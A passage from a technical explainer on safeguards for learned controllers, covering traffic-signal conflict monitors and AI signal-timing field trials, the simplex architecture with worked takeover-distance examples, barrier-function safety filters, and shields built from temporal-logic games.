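| Greens out of step with the next signal | Can reduce it | Don't prevent it | No check |

Only the monitor is independent hardware. The first two layers are software, often running on the same computer as the policy or on one that accepts commands from it, and a bug or a wrong setting can disable them. Preventing the harms in the last three rows therefore depends entirely on software, even if the monitor works perfectly.

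The monitor already reads the red lamps and has a clock, so it could enforce a maximum red, but without vehicle detectors it would sometimes trip for no reason. At three in the morning, for example, a side street may properly stay red for an hour because nobody is there. With detectors, the monitor could distinguish an empty street from one where vehicles are waiting, but it would then depend on sensors that fail far more often than a voltage reading.

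A monitor is also poorly suited to handling a red that lasts too long. The waiting side street should get a green, but the monitor can only put the whole intersection into flash, which may cause more delay than the long red did.

### Trials on real roads

Field trials of AI signal timing have become common since 2025, but few of them let a trained policy run the lights unsupervised. Zou and colleagues report one of the better-documented trials, at ten connected intersections in the business district of a large Chinese city. For six weeks, the city alternated week by week between *Traffic-R1* and manual control. The researchers measured queues on weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30.

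With the learned policy, the average queue was 9.3% shorter and the maximum queue 4.4% shorter. The operators' daily work fell from over two hours to over half an hour. Alternating the methods by week avoided comparing one season with another, but it left only about three weeks for each method, and the results don't include a margin of error. They also omit the longest wait on any approach, which would be needed to spot a neglected side street.

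Zou and colleagues judged fully online control infeasible in public infrastructure because of regulation and safety requirements. During routine operation in the trial, a separate program forecast the next day's traffic from 30 days of records, the model wrote a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority approved it before use. The model made immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. The trial therefore provides good evidence about a learned planner with human approval, but little evidence about a policy that acts alone every few seconds.

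In a separate test on descriptions of real incidents at single intersections, such as a crash in one lane, the model's choice matched the traffic managers' response 85% of the time. The other 15% of its choices were also permitted phases, so a monitor would have accepted them, which is why supervision is useful during incidents.

A different kind of system has run one busy intersection in San Anselmo, California, since August 2025. According to USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it tracks vehicles and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best timing from a set of allowable plans. This search through simulated futures doesn't require a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The set of allowable plans is a clear example of the first layer.

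USDOT reports a reduction of about 30% in time spent at the intersection. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports that the initial analysis came from the system's maker, Roundabout Technologies, and that the town is redoing the study because the comparison was imperfect. A town official put the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, which works out to about 5 seconds per vehicle. The town still plans to extend the system to all 12 of its signals.

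Beijing has larger deployments. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that 62 intersections in the Chaoyang district have used a set of AI agents since June 2026. One agent diagnoses congestion, another writes a new timing plan, and a third sends it to the signals. Average delay at the main intersections fell by at least 15%, and stops along the main roads fell by 25.2%. The newspaper describes the agents as a complete automatic loop and mentions no approval step for individual plans. If there is none, this arrangement is less cautious than the one in *Traffic-R1*.

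In the Haidian district, a system at 19 intersections generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a road is congested. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the intersections. If the software enforces a 15-second ceiling, a faulty policy could add at most 15 seconds per cycle to the wait on the crossing road. Neither Beijing report describes a control group, so changes in traffic may account for part of the improvement.

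The clearest case of reinforcement learning in continuous use on a road involves speed limits rather than traffic lights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, trained a policy in a simulator and installed it on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 67 controllers set the variable speed limits. It made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, and preliminary data show a 26% lower crash rate. The deployment shows that a trained policy can run at scale on a public road, but a poor speed limit disrupts traffic less than a green withheld for ten minutes.

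### Results from simulators

Simulated results are usually better than those from the street. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay in medium traffic by 46.3% compared with a fixed timetable and by 34.4% compared with actuated control, in which detectors extend or end a green light according to simple rules.

Simulations based on real streets give smaller gains. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2024), Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues modelled several intersections in Coral Gables, Florida, and found 4.9% to 19.9% less delay than with actuated control, depending on the time of day. USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 19% in total time spent, compared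 with the city's own signal plan.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) objects that researchers often test learned controllers mainly against fixed timetables, even though adaptive systems are the prevailing practice. A controller that easily beats a timetable may be no better than the equipment a city already owns.

Simulators are more useful for showing how badly a policy can fail. Zou and colleagues tested several learned methods on traffic data from the city of Jinan. With one of them, Efficient-CoLight, trips averaged 263 seconds when it had trained on the same road network and 663 seconds when it had trained on a different one, compared with 453 seconds under a fixed timetable. Efficient-CoLight used only permitted phases in both cases.

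Unfamiliar demand may cause the same kind of failure on a familiar network, for example when a stadium empties or a nearby bridge closes. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists good performance under demand outside the training set as a key challenge for real use. It measures a controller's capacity region, the combinations of traffic flows it can serve without ever-growing queues. This test is more useful than average delay because it shows both how well a policy performs on an ordinary day and when demand exceeds what it can handle.

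### What flashing costs

Flash protects drivers from conflicting greens, but it also causes delay and crashes. Suppose an intersection handles 1,500 vehicles an hour and flashes red in all directions for two hours before a technician arrives. If each of the 3,000 drivers loses only 10 seconds, the total delay is 500 vehicle-minutes, twice the waiting time during the ten-minute red on the side street.

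In heavy traffic the delay is far greater. If drivers take turns and one gets through every three seconds, the intersection handles 1,200 vehicles an hour, 300 fewer than arrive. After two hours, 600 vehicles are waiting and the total delay is about 36,000 vehicle-minutes. Many drivers would find another route before the queue grew that long, but this would move the congestion to other roads.

Flash is also harder for drivers to interpret than a normal signal. TxDOT warns that mixing types of flash can confuse drivers who are used to flashing red on every approach. In Texas, a scheduled night-time flash typically shows yellow to the main road and red to the side road, while a malfunction flash shows red to both. A driver facing flashing red can't see the crossing road's signal. Assuming that crossing traffic will stop when it actually has flashing yellow can cause a serious side-on crash.

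TxDOT gives no crash rates for flash. Figures from scheduled night-time flash would be a poor substitute, because it happens in light traffic at a predictable hour, while a malfunction can surprise drivers during rush hour.

A rough calculation can still show the scale. TAMC counted 106 intersection collisions on the Highway 68 corridor in five years. Its chart covers nine intersections, so they averaged about 2.4 collisions each per year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a malfunction flash triples the hourly crash rate and lasts four hours. Each flash would then add about 0.002 collisions, or one for every 465 flashes. A city with several hundred flashes a year would see an extra crash or two annually.

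### One bad request in a million

A learned controller that relies on the monitor to catch its mistakes could cause that many. An intersection with four phases and a 90-second cycle changes phase 160 times an hour, or 3,840 times a day. Suppose the policy requests conflicting greens once in every million changes, and nothing screens its requests before they reach the lamps. The monitor catches each of these conflicts.

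At 3,840 changes a day and one latch per million changes, the intersection latches into flash about every 260 days. If each repair takes four hours, the signal works normally 99.94% of the time. A city with 500 such signals makes 1.92 million changes a day, so about two intersections latch each day, or 700 a year, and a technician has to reset each one. Under the crash assumptions above, these flashes would cause about 1.5 extra collisions a year.

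An error rate of one in a million would be a constant burden on the maintenance crew here, though it would be excellent for most learned systems. If software in front of the monitor rejects 99% of the conflicting requests, a given intersection latches about once in 71 years, and one somewhere in the city does about once in 52 days. This screening is useful even if it is less trustworthy than the monitor, because the monitor still acts on any request the software misses.

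The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, one at a time, but learned controllers often fail in particular situations. If a hundred intersections run the same policy and a storm produces the same strange sensor readings at all of them, many could trip within minutes. The yearly average might still be low, but a crew that can reset two signals a day would need weeks to finish.

A controller can also cause flash without showing a wrong light. The draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA lets the timing computer request flash from the monitor by message, either until the computer withdraws the request or until someone resets the monitor. This is sensible for a computer that detects its own fault, but it also lets a faulty computer stop normal service at any time. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a Michigan field test in which the monitor prevented conflicting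 greens but not disruption by legal displays or forced flash.

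## How does the simplex architecture decide when to take over?

A traffic signal monitor can wait until two conflicting greens are on and then switch the lights to flashing. A moving car or a running chemical process has no such fallback, so its safeguard has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The simplex architecture has three parts: an untrusted controller that normally runs the system, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and switching logic that moves control from one to the other. The logic switches to the backup when waiting any longer could put the system in a state from which the backup can't recover.

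### A way to upgrade running factories

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed simplex in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could change control software without stopping work. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve its output. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped the whole process.

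The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't help with bugs, because every copy has the same ones. It also makes software hard to upgrade. If one computer out of three gets new software, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If two get the new software and it has a bug, the system follows their faulty output.

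Sha and colleagues instead allowed the controllers to behave differently, as long as each met the same safety requirements. They compared this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which differ greatly but both keep the passengers alive. They divided a plant's states into operational states, in which it does its work; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and hazardous states in between. For equipment that can't simply fail safely, a trusted safety unit sits between the new controller and the rest of the system and can hold the controller in a safe state.

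A new controller first receives live measurements and computes commands that are not used. It gets control only after its output has settled.

Sha's group demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Members of the audience edited the control software while it ran and inserted any bugs they liked, but couldn't make the balancing worse than it had been. A second demonstration used three computers and withstood sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to an industrial process that deposits thin films from a vapour.

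Sha's best-known account of the idea is the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other. A learned controller can serve as the second, untrusted algorithm without any change to this design.

### The recoverable set

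The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it by two conditions: no state in the set is unsafe, and if the backup takes control in any of these states, the next state is also in the set. The system therefore stays in the set while the backup is in control, so the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

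Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows state *s* under command *a*, and let *β*(*s*) be the backup's command in state *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of safe states such that *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R* whenever *s* is in *R*.

Each backup has its own recoverable set. A backup that can steer as well as brake can rescue a car from more situations than one that only brakes. No recoverable set can extend beyond the largest set that any controller could keep safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is outside even this set.

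At each check, the switching logic lets the untrusted controller continue only if the system will stay safe until the next check and still be in the recoverable set then, whatever the controller commands in the meantime. If the logic can read the proposed command, and the actuators are guaranteed to carry out that command and no other, the logic only has to test that command.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to run the test. The first, which takes the least computation, is to shrink the recoverable set in advance by the maximum distance the system can move between checks, then test whether the current state is inside the smaller set. The second is to simulate one step with the proposed command. The third, for systems whose response is uncertain, is to compute every state that might follow and check all of them.

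### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the switching logic runs every 0.1 seconds.

A car with speed *v* and braking *b* needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, which is 10 metres here. A car 10 metres from the obstacle is therefore just inside the recoverable set, but the logic must take over earlier because the untrusted controller could accelerate for 0.1 seconds before the next check. In that time the car would travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. It would then need another 10.4 metres to stop, so the logic must take over about 11.4 metres from the obstacle.

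With maximum acceleration *a* and a time *T* between checks, the takeover distance is

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

In the worst case, the car is just over 11.4 metres from the obstacle at one check, so the learned controller stays in charge and accelerates. At the next check, the car is 10.4 metres away and moving at 10.2 m/s. The backup brakes, and the car stops as it reaches the obstacle. A real design would add a safety margin.

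Now suppose the road is wet and the tyres can provide only 3 m/s². After 10.4 metres of braking, the car is still moving at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), and it hits the obstacle. The logic switched when it should have, and the proof is still correct for a car that brakes at 5 m/s², but the model of the road was wrong.

Every proof of this kind depends on a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, so the original simplex design may stop working just when it is needed. They propose a more robust version for such cases.

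The table shows how the takeover distance at 10 m/s depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Take over at |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 m |
| The logic can see that the controller is already braking at 2 m/s² | 10.6 m |
| The car may be 0.5 m closer and 0.3 m/s faster than the sensors indicate | 12.6 m |
| The designer assumes braking of only 3 m/s² | 18.4 m |
| The logic checks once a second | 25.4 m |

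Designing for the wet road prevents the crash, but on a dry road the backup then brakes 7 metres earlier than it needs to.

### Finding the set when there is no formula

Few systems have a stopping formula as simple as the car's, so engineers usually find the recoverable set with a Lyapunov function or reachability analysis.

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that behaves like the energy of a marble settling in a bowl. The number is zero at the state the backup aims for, positive everywhere else, and falls continually while the backup is in control. A system that starts with a value below some threshold therefore stays below it under the backup. Engineers set the threshold as high as they can without including any unsafe state in the region below it.

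Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a real pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The state *x* consists of two angles and two speeds. The function is *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a four-by-four table of weights, and they scaled it to equal 1 at the edge of the region, which is an ellipsoid. Their chip calculates the value in less than half a microsecond. But the true recoverable set is rarely an ellipsoid, so the calculation leaves out many states that the backup could handle. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a related kind of proof to find the set.

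Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward under the backup, one step at a time. When a step adds no new states, the analysis covers all future time. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that must stay between −3 and 8. Each cycle, the command "up" raises it by 2 and "down" lowers it by 1. The backup chooses "down" for values between 0 and 5, and "up" for values from 0 down to −5. If the quantity starts between 0 and 1, the backup never takes it above 2 or below −1. The range from −1 to 2 is therefore recoverable.

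This method can find regions of any shape, but no algorithm can compute them exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. The software therefore encloses the true set of reachable states in simpler shapes that are slightly too big. The excess accumulates over many steps until the analysis includes dangerous states the system would never reach, and engineers have to exclude safe starting points.

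Either way, the calculated region is smaller than the real one, which is safe but makes the backup take over too early. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing methods for designing backups neither try to maximize the safe region nor set a deadline for the recovery.

### Handing control back

In the original simplex, as Phan and colleagues describe it, an unrecoverable command disabled the untrusted controller until someone re-enabled it by hand. A signal monitor also latches. This suits a faulty upgrade, but if a learned controller makes one mistake an hour and otherwise outperforms the backup, disabling it after each mistake loses much of that better performance.

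Returning control automatically can cause chattering, in which the two controllers alternate rapidly. If the backup gives up control as soon as the state is back inside the boundary, the untrusted controller can push the state out again one step later. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it.

Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the network's proposed command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle by the next step. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for at least four steps. For other systems, the backup returns control only if simulating the learned controller for several steps triggers no takeover.

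The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built has a wider gap between the thresholds for taking over and returning control. Its backup takes over when the Lyapunov value reaches 1 and returns control when the value falls below 0.1. In one test, someone gave the pendulum a hard push and the neural network drove it towards instability. The backup took over, brought the rod close to upright and handed control back.

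Hysteresis is less useful when the untrusted controller always heads for the boundary. Maderbacher and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks with a controller that always kept the inflow high. The backup repeatedly closed the valve to prevent an overflow, and the two controllers alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. The water stayed within its limits, but only a better controller would have ended the switching.

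### Retraining after a takeover

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, retrains the neural network while the backup controller is in charge. The network continues to propose commands, and a simulation predicts what each one would have done. Training gives unrecoverable commands a large penalty, which makes the network less likely to propose them.

In 10,000 simulated rover trips through a field of obstacles, the backup took over in 456, and the network received about 71,000 training updates during those takeovers. The researchers then tested the network from before and after this training, without a backup, from the same 1,000 starting points. Trips with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and trips that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training with 3 million extra samples helped less, probably because takeovers concentrate the training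 on situations the network handles badly. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the result gives little evidence of how the retrained network would do with obstacles in other places.

Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin once it is in the body, so the backup's strongest action is to switch the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it no longer did so in any run. The guarantee covers only dangerously low blood sugar, because switching off the pump can't lower high blood sugar.

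Phan and colleagues also compared two ways to use a safeguard while training networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In the first, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own unrecoverable command and a penalty. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties gave none in 500 steps. A controller may come to depend on its safeguard if it is never penalized for its mistakes.

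### A backup that nobody has proved safe

Some of the best candidates for a backup are hard to verify, such as a second neural network or a planner that repeatedly searches for a good route. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduces Black-Box Simplex, which allows such backups by checking safety at run time rather than at the design stage.

In this design, the backup supplies a plan that ends in a state the system can hold, such as a standstill. At each check, the logic simulates the untrusted controller's next command followed by the backup's plan. If the whole sequence is safe, the logic passes the command on and stores the plan. Otherwise, it rejects the command and carries out the next step of the last plan it stored.

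For example, suppose a car has a stored plan to brake in its lane. The backup now proposes swerving left, but a barrier is in the way. The simulation shows a collision, so the car brakes as planned. A bad proposal may slow the car, but it can't cause a crash as long as the simulation is accurate and the first stored plan was safe.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* applies the method to groups of robots controlled by a route planner and groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The checks prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

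Checks of this kind require more computing during operation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that they may not finish in time on a small onboard computer. If a check times out, the system can follow its stored plan, but with frequent timeouts the untrusted controller would rarely be in control.

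### Enlarging the region

Taking over too early loses the performance that justified using the learned controller. It can also lead people to disable the safeguard, as an F-16 pilot warned. Several recent designs therefore try to enlarge the set of states known to be recoverable without weakening the proof.

Maderbacher and colleagues' adaptive simplex extends the set during operation. In their small example, the known set runs from −1 to 2. If the untrusted controller requests "up" at 2, which would take the quantity to 4, ordinary simplex would reject the request. The adaptive version analyses what the backup would do from 4, finds that it would bring the quantity safely back down, and adds the new states to the set.

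The next request would take the quantity to 6. The backup has no specific instruction for that value, so it would let the quantity keep rising past the limit of 8. A repair procedure searches for a short series of commands that leads back to the known set. It finds "down, down" and adds it to the backup's rules. A second repair extends the set to 8.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The backup steers to the middle of the road and stops. The first lap required many new proofs, but the number later settled at about 40 per lap. On a desktop computer, the initial analysis took 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second and an ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. Even a second may be too long for a moving car, so the backup can take over while the proof runs. The result is then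 available for the next lap. Repairs were much slower. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, and the researchers recommend making repairs in a simulator before installation.

Larger additions cover more states when the proof succeeds, but the proof fails more often. In 15,000 control cycles, the smallest addition size led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 takeovers, and the largest led to 803 extensions and 268 takeovers.

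The water tanks had a rule with a deadline as well as a limit. If the level in one tank fell below 12 centimetres, it had to reach 30 centimetres within 30 time units. When the controller never let water in, the backup opened the valve at the last moment that still allowed it to meet the deadline. A maximum wait at a traffic signal is the same kind of rule. With reliable vehicle detectors, a simplex design could give a waiting side street a green light in time.

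Jäger and colleagues make the region depend on the situation. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path, and how far it can stray and still recover depends on the bend ahead. A single fixed region would have to allow for the worst bend everywhere. They calculated separate regions for small ranges of curvature, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. The logic combines only the regions for the bends the robot is about to meet. This gives the untrusted controller more room on a gentle path, provided the robot measures the path correctly. Averaging measurements over many points reduces noise but can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is.

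The robot also has two backups, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, the average distance from the path at takeover was 0.41 metres with the slow backup, 0.39 with the fast one and 0.44 with both. Adding the fast backup to the slow one therefore let the untrusted controller stray about 3 centimetres further, on average, before takeover.

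Slowing down in stages is another way to avoid choosing between full speed and a stop. Nesti and colleagues put three zones around a rover that can travel at about 3 m/s. The outer zone limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, the middle zone to 1 m/s, and the inner zone stops it until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle.

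The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and large side zones would have caused many nuisance trips. The researchers kept these zones small, reasoning that the neural network never commanded more than 1 m/s. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The rover swerved more but finished the course without a safety stop. The size of the side zones still relied on an assumption about the network's output, which the zones were meant to guard against.

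### When the model is wrong

Jäger and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how a real machine's behaviour differs from what was proved about it. They repeatedly made the untrusted controller fail by reversing its steering, and recorded how far the robot strayed from its path. The switching logic ran a check every 0.05 seconds. In a simulation that matched the model used for the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs.

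They then used a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths. The circles and speeds differed, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| How far ahead the logic looked | Realistic simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
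| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The one-step check had worked in theory, but the real robot using it ended up more than 11 metres from a path it was supposed to stay within 1 metre of. The model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead compensated for these errors by triggering the takeover earlier, but the researchers found the right horizon by trial and had no proof it would be enough. They suggest including the missing effects in the model instead.

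The second backup also performed worse on the real robot than in simulation. At 0.5 seconds, the real robot broke the 1-metre limit only in tests that used both backups, and the violations happened when the logic switched directly to the fast backup. The 3 centimetres gained in simulation came from a margin that the real robot needed.

The team then used a horizon of 0.6 seconds and let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot around an outdoor track. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in three runs. The backup took over about once per run for roughly a second, not counting some activations at the start and finish that the researchers excluded. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often a rare failure would occur.

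Timing can also differ from the plan. The switching check took 0.03 milliseconds on average but 4.1 in the worst case, within a 50-millisecond control period. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment had a much smaller margin, with a control period of 4 milliseconds and a delay of up to 3.98 in getting an output from the network. Their monitor switches to the backup if an output arrives late.

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction, partly because time was so short, and checked only the pendulum's current state. In principle, one bad command could then carry the pendulum past the true boundary before the next check. They argue that their ellipsoid is conservative enough to make this unlikely. It never happened in their experiments, and they found no unrecoverable states among those they sampled inside the ellipsoid when they varied the model's parameters by 5%. They acknowledge that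 this sampling is no guarantee and that other designs should take the prediction into account.

### When the measurement is wrong

The switching rule also needs the system's state, which the logic can only estimate from sensor readings. A common solution is to check every state consistent with the readings, and *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* uses reachability analysis to do this. In the braking example, allowing for errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.3 m/s moves the takeover from 11.4 to 12.6 metres. This works only if the true error stays within the assumed limits, and an attacker who feeds in false readings can exceed them.

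Sensors can also miss an object. The simulated rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* measures distance along 32 lines, and its safety calculation assumes that no obstacle sticks out more than 1 centimetre into the gap between two neighbouring lines. A thin pole could stand in such a gap undetected. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because all 12 obstacles were discs at least half a metre across.

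## Can a safeguard correct a command instead of taking over?

In the simplex architecture, the backup replaces the learned controller's command completely, even when a slightly weaker command would have been safe. A safety filter makes a smaller change. If the controller commands a pump to fill a tank too fast, the filter lowers the flow to a safe rate and leaves the controller in control of the pump.

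Engineers build filters mainly with barrier functions or shields. Barrier functions suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as a water level or a speed, while shields suit systems that move between distinct states, such as the phases of a traffic signal.

### A speed limit that tightens near the edge

A barrier function *h*(*x*) assigns each state *x* a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For a tank that overflows at 10 metres, *h* can be the space left, which is 10 minus the level. At 9 metres *h* is 1, and at 10.2 metres it is −0.2.

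The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when the system is far from the limit, where *h* is large, but not to fall at all at the limit, where *h* is zero. A system that starts in a safe state and obeys the condition therefore stays safe.

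Suppose the outflow lowers the level by 0.2 metres a minute and *α* is 0.5 per minute. If the pump raises the level by *u* metres a minute, *h* changes at a rate of 0.2 − *u*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.2 + 0.5 × (10 − level).

At 9.0 metres the filter allows a filling rate of 0.7 metres a minute, so it cuts a request for 1.0 to 0.7 but passes a request for 0.5 unchanged. The limit falls to 0.3 at 9.8 metres and to 0.2, which equals the outflow, at 10.0 metres. If the controller keeps requesting 1.0, the space left below 10.0 metres shrinks by about 39% a minute but never reaches zero.

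The value of *α* determines how early the filter acts. With *α* at 0.5, it first cuts a request for 1.0 at 8.4 metres. With *α* at 2, it first cuts the request at 9.6 metres, but more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off between an early, gradual response and a late, abrupt one.

The filter also has to run often enough. If it ran once every three minutes, it would allow 0.7 at 9.0 metres, and the level would reach 10.5 metres before the next check. For this tank, the longest safe interval is 1/*α*, or two minutes.

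### Finding the nearest safe command

With one pump, the nearest safe command is the lower of the request and the limit. With several pumps, the filter also has to divide the reduction among them. Suppose the controller requests rates of 0.8 and 0.2 from two pumps, and their combined limit is 0.7. An optimiser finds the pair of rates that meets the limit with the smallest sum of squared changes, which is 0.65 and 0.05. This kind of problem is a quadratic program. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

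A car needs a more complicated barrier function, because its controller commands acceleration, which affects the distance to an obstacle only by changing the speed. One solution is to let *h* be the distance minus the stopping distance. Suppose *α* is 0.5 per second and the car, as in the simplex example, travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². At 40 metres from the obstacle, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s². At 20 metres it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres it requires full braking.

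The simplex logic did nothing to this car until 11.4 metres and then braked as hard as it could. The filter gives a smoother ride but interferes much sooner, starting to reduce an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 38 metres.

Sometimes no safe command exists. If the tank's pump can't run slower than 0.3 metres a minute, the filter has no safe command available above 9.8 metres, and the tank overflows. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where a safe command always exists, for systems with simple linear behaviour.

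Another approach lets the optimiser break the condition at a high penalty. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) do this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* for robots that control their acceleration. The optimiser then always returns a command, but the strict guarantee no longer holds.

The nearest safe command can also be useless. If a pillar stands directly between a robot and its goal, the smallest correction may be to stop in front of the pillar, where the robot can stay forever without breaking any rule.

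### A sensor that reads 0.3 metres low

The filter's guarantee applies to the level the sensor reports. The table shows what happens in the tank when the sensor reads 0.3 metres too low. Rates are in metres per minute, and any rate above 0.2 raises the level.

| True level | Allowed with a correct sensor | Allowed with the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 9.8 m | 0.30 | 0.45 |
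| 10.0 m | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 10.3 m | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the controller keeps requesting 1.0, a tank that starts at 9.0 metres overflows after about three minutes. The filter makes no calculation error, and the level it records never passes 10 metres.

Setting the filter's limit at 9.7 metres would prevent this overflow, but it wouldn't help if the sensor stuck. With a reading frozen at 8.7 metres, the revised filter would allow 0.7 indefinitely, and the level would rise by half a metre every minute.

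### Building a shield by solving a game

Suppose a road with a traffic signal crosses a railway, and the signal can change every 4 seconds. Each green has to last at least three of these 4-second steps and be followed by one step of yellow, and the signal has to be red whenever a train is on the crossing.

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The train rule is G(train → red). The minimum-green rule is G((red ∧ X green) → (XX green ∧ XXX green)), meaning that if the signal is red now and green at the next step, it must stay green for two more steps.

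The designer can't tell from the rules when it is too late to act, so the designer adds a model of the surroundings. In this model, a detector gives a warning four steps before each train arrives. The signal has five states: red, yellow, and the first, second, and any later step of green. The train has six: absent, present, and one, two, three or four steps away. Together they make 30 combinations.

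Software then treats the problem as a game. At each step the controller picks the next display, and an opponent representing the outside world decides whether a train sets off the detector. The software first marks the four combinations that break the train rule, in which a train is present while the display is yellow or at any step of green. It then marks every combination from which the opponent can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more.

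This adds six combinations. In one of them, the signal is in its first step of green and a train is three steps away. This breaks no rule yet, but the signal needs four more steps to reach red.

The shield allows any command that leads to an unmarked combination. It therefore blocks any new green light once a warning has begun, and it forces a long green to yellow when the train is two steps away. If the detector gave only three steps' warning, any new green might coincide with the start of a warning, and the shield would hold the road at red forever. A designer can find this conflict between the rules and the detector before installing anything.

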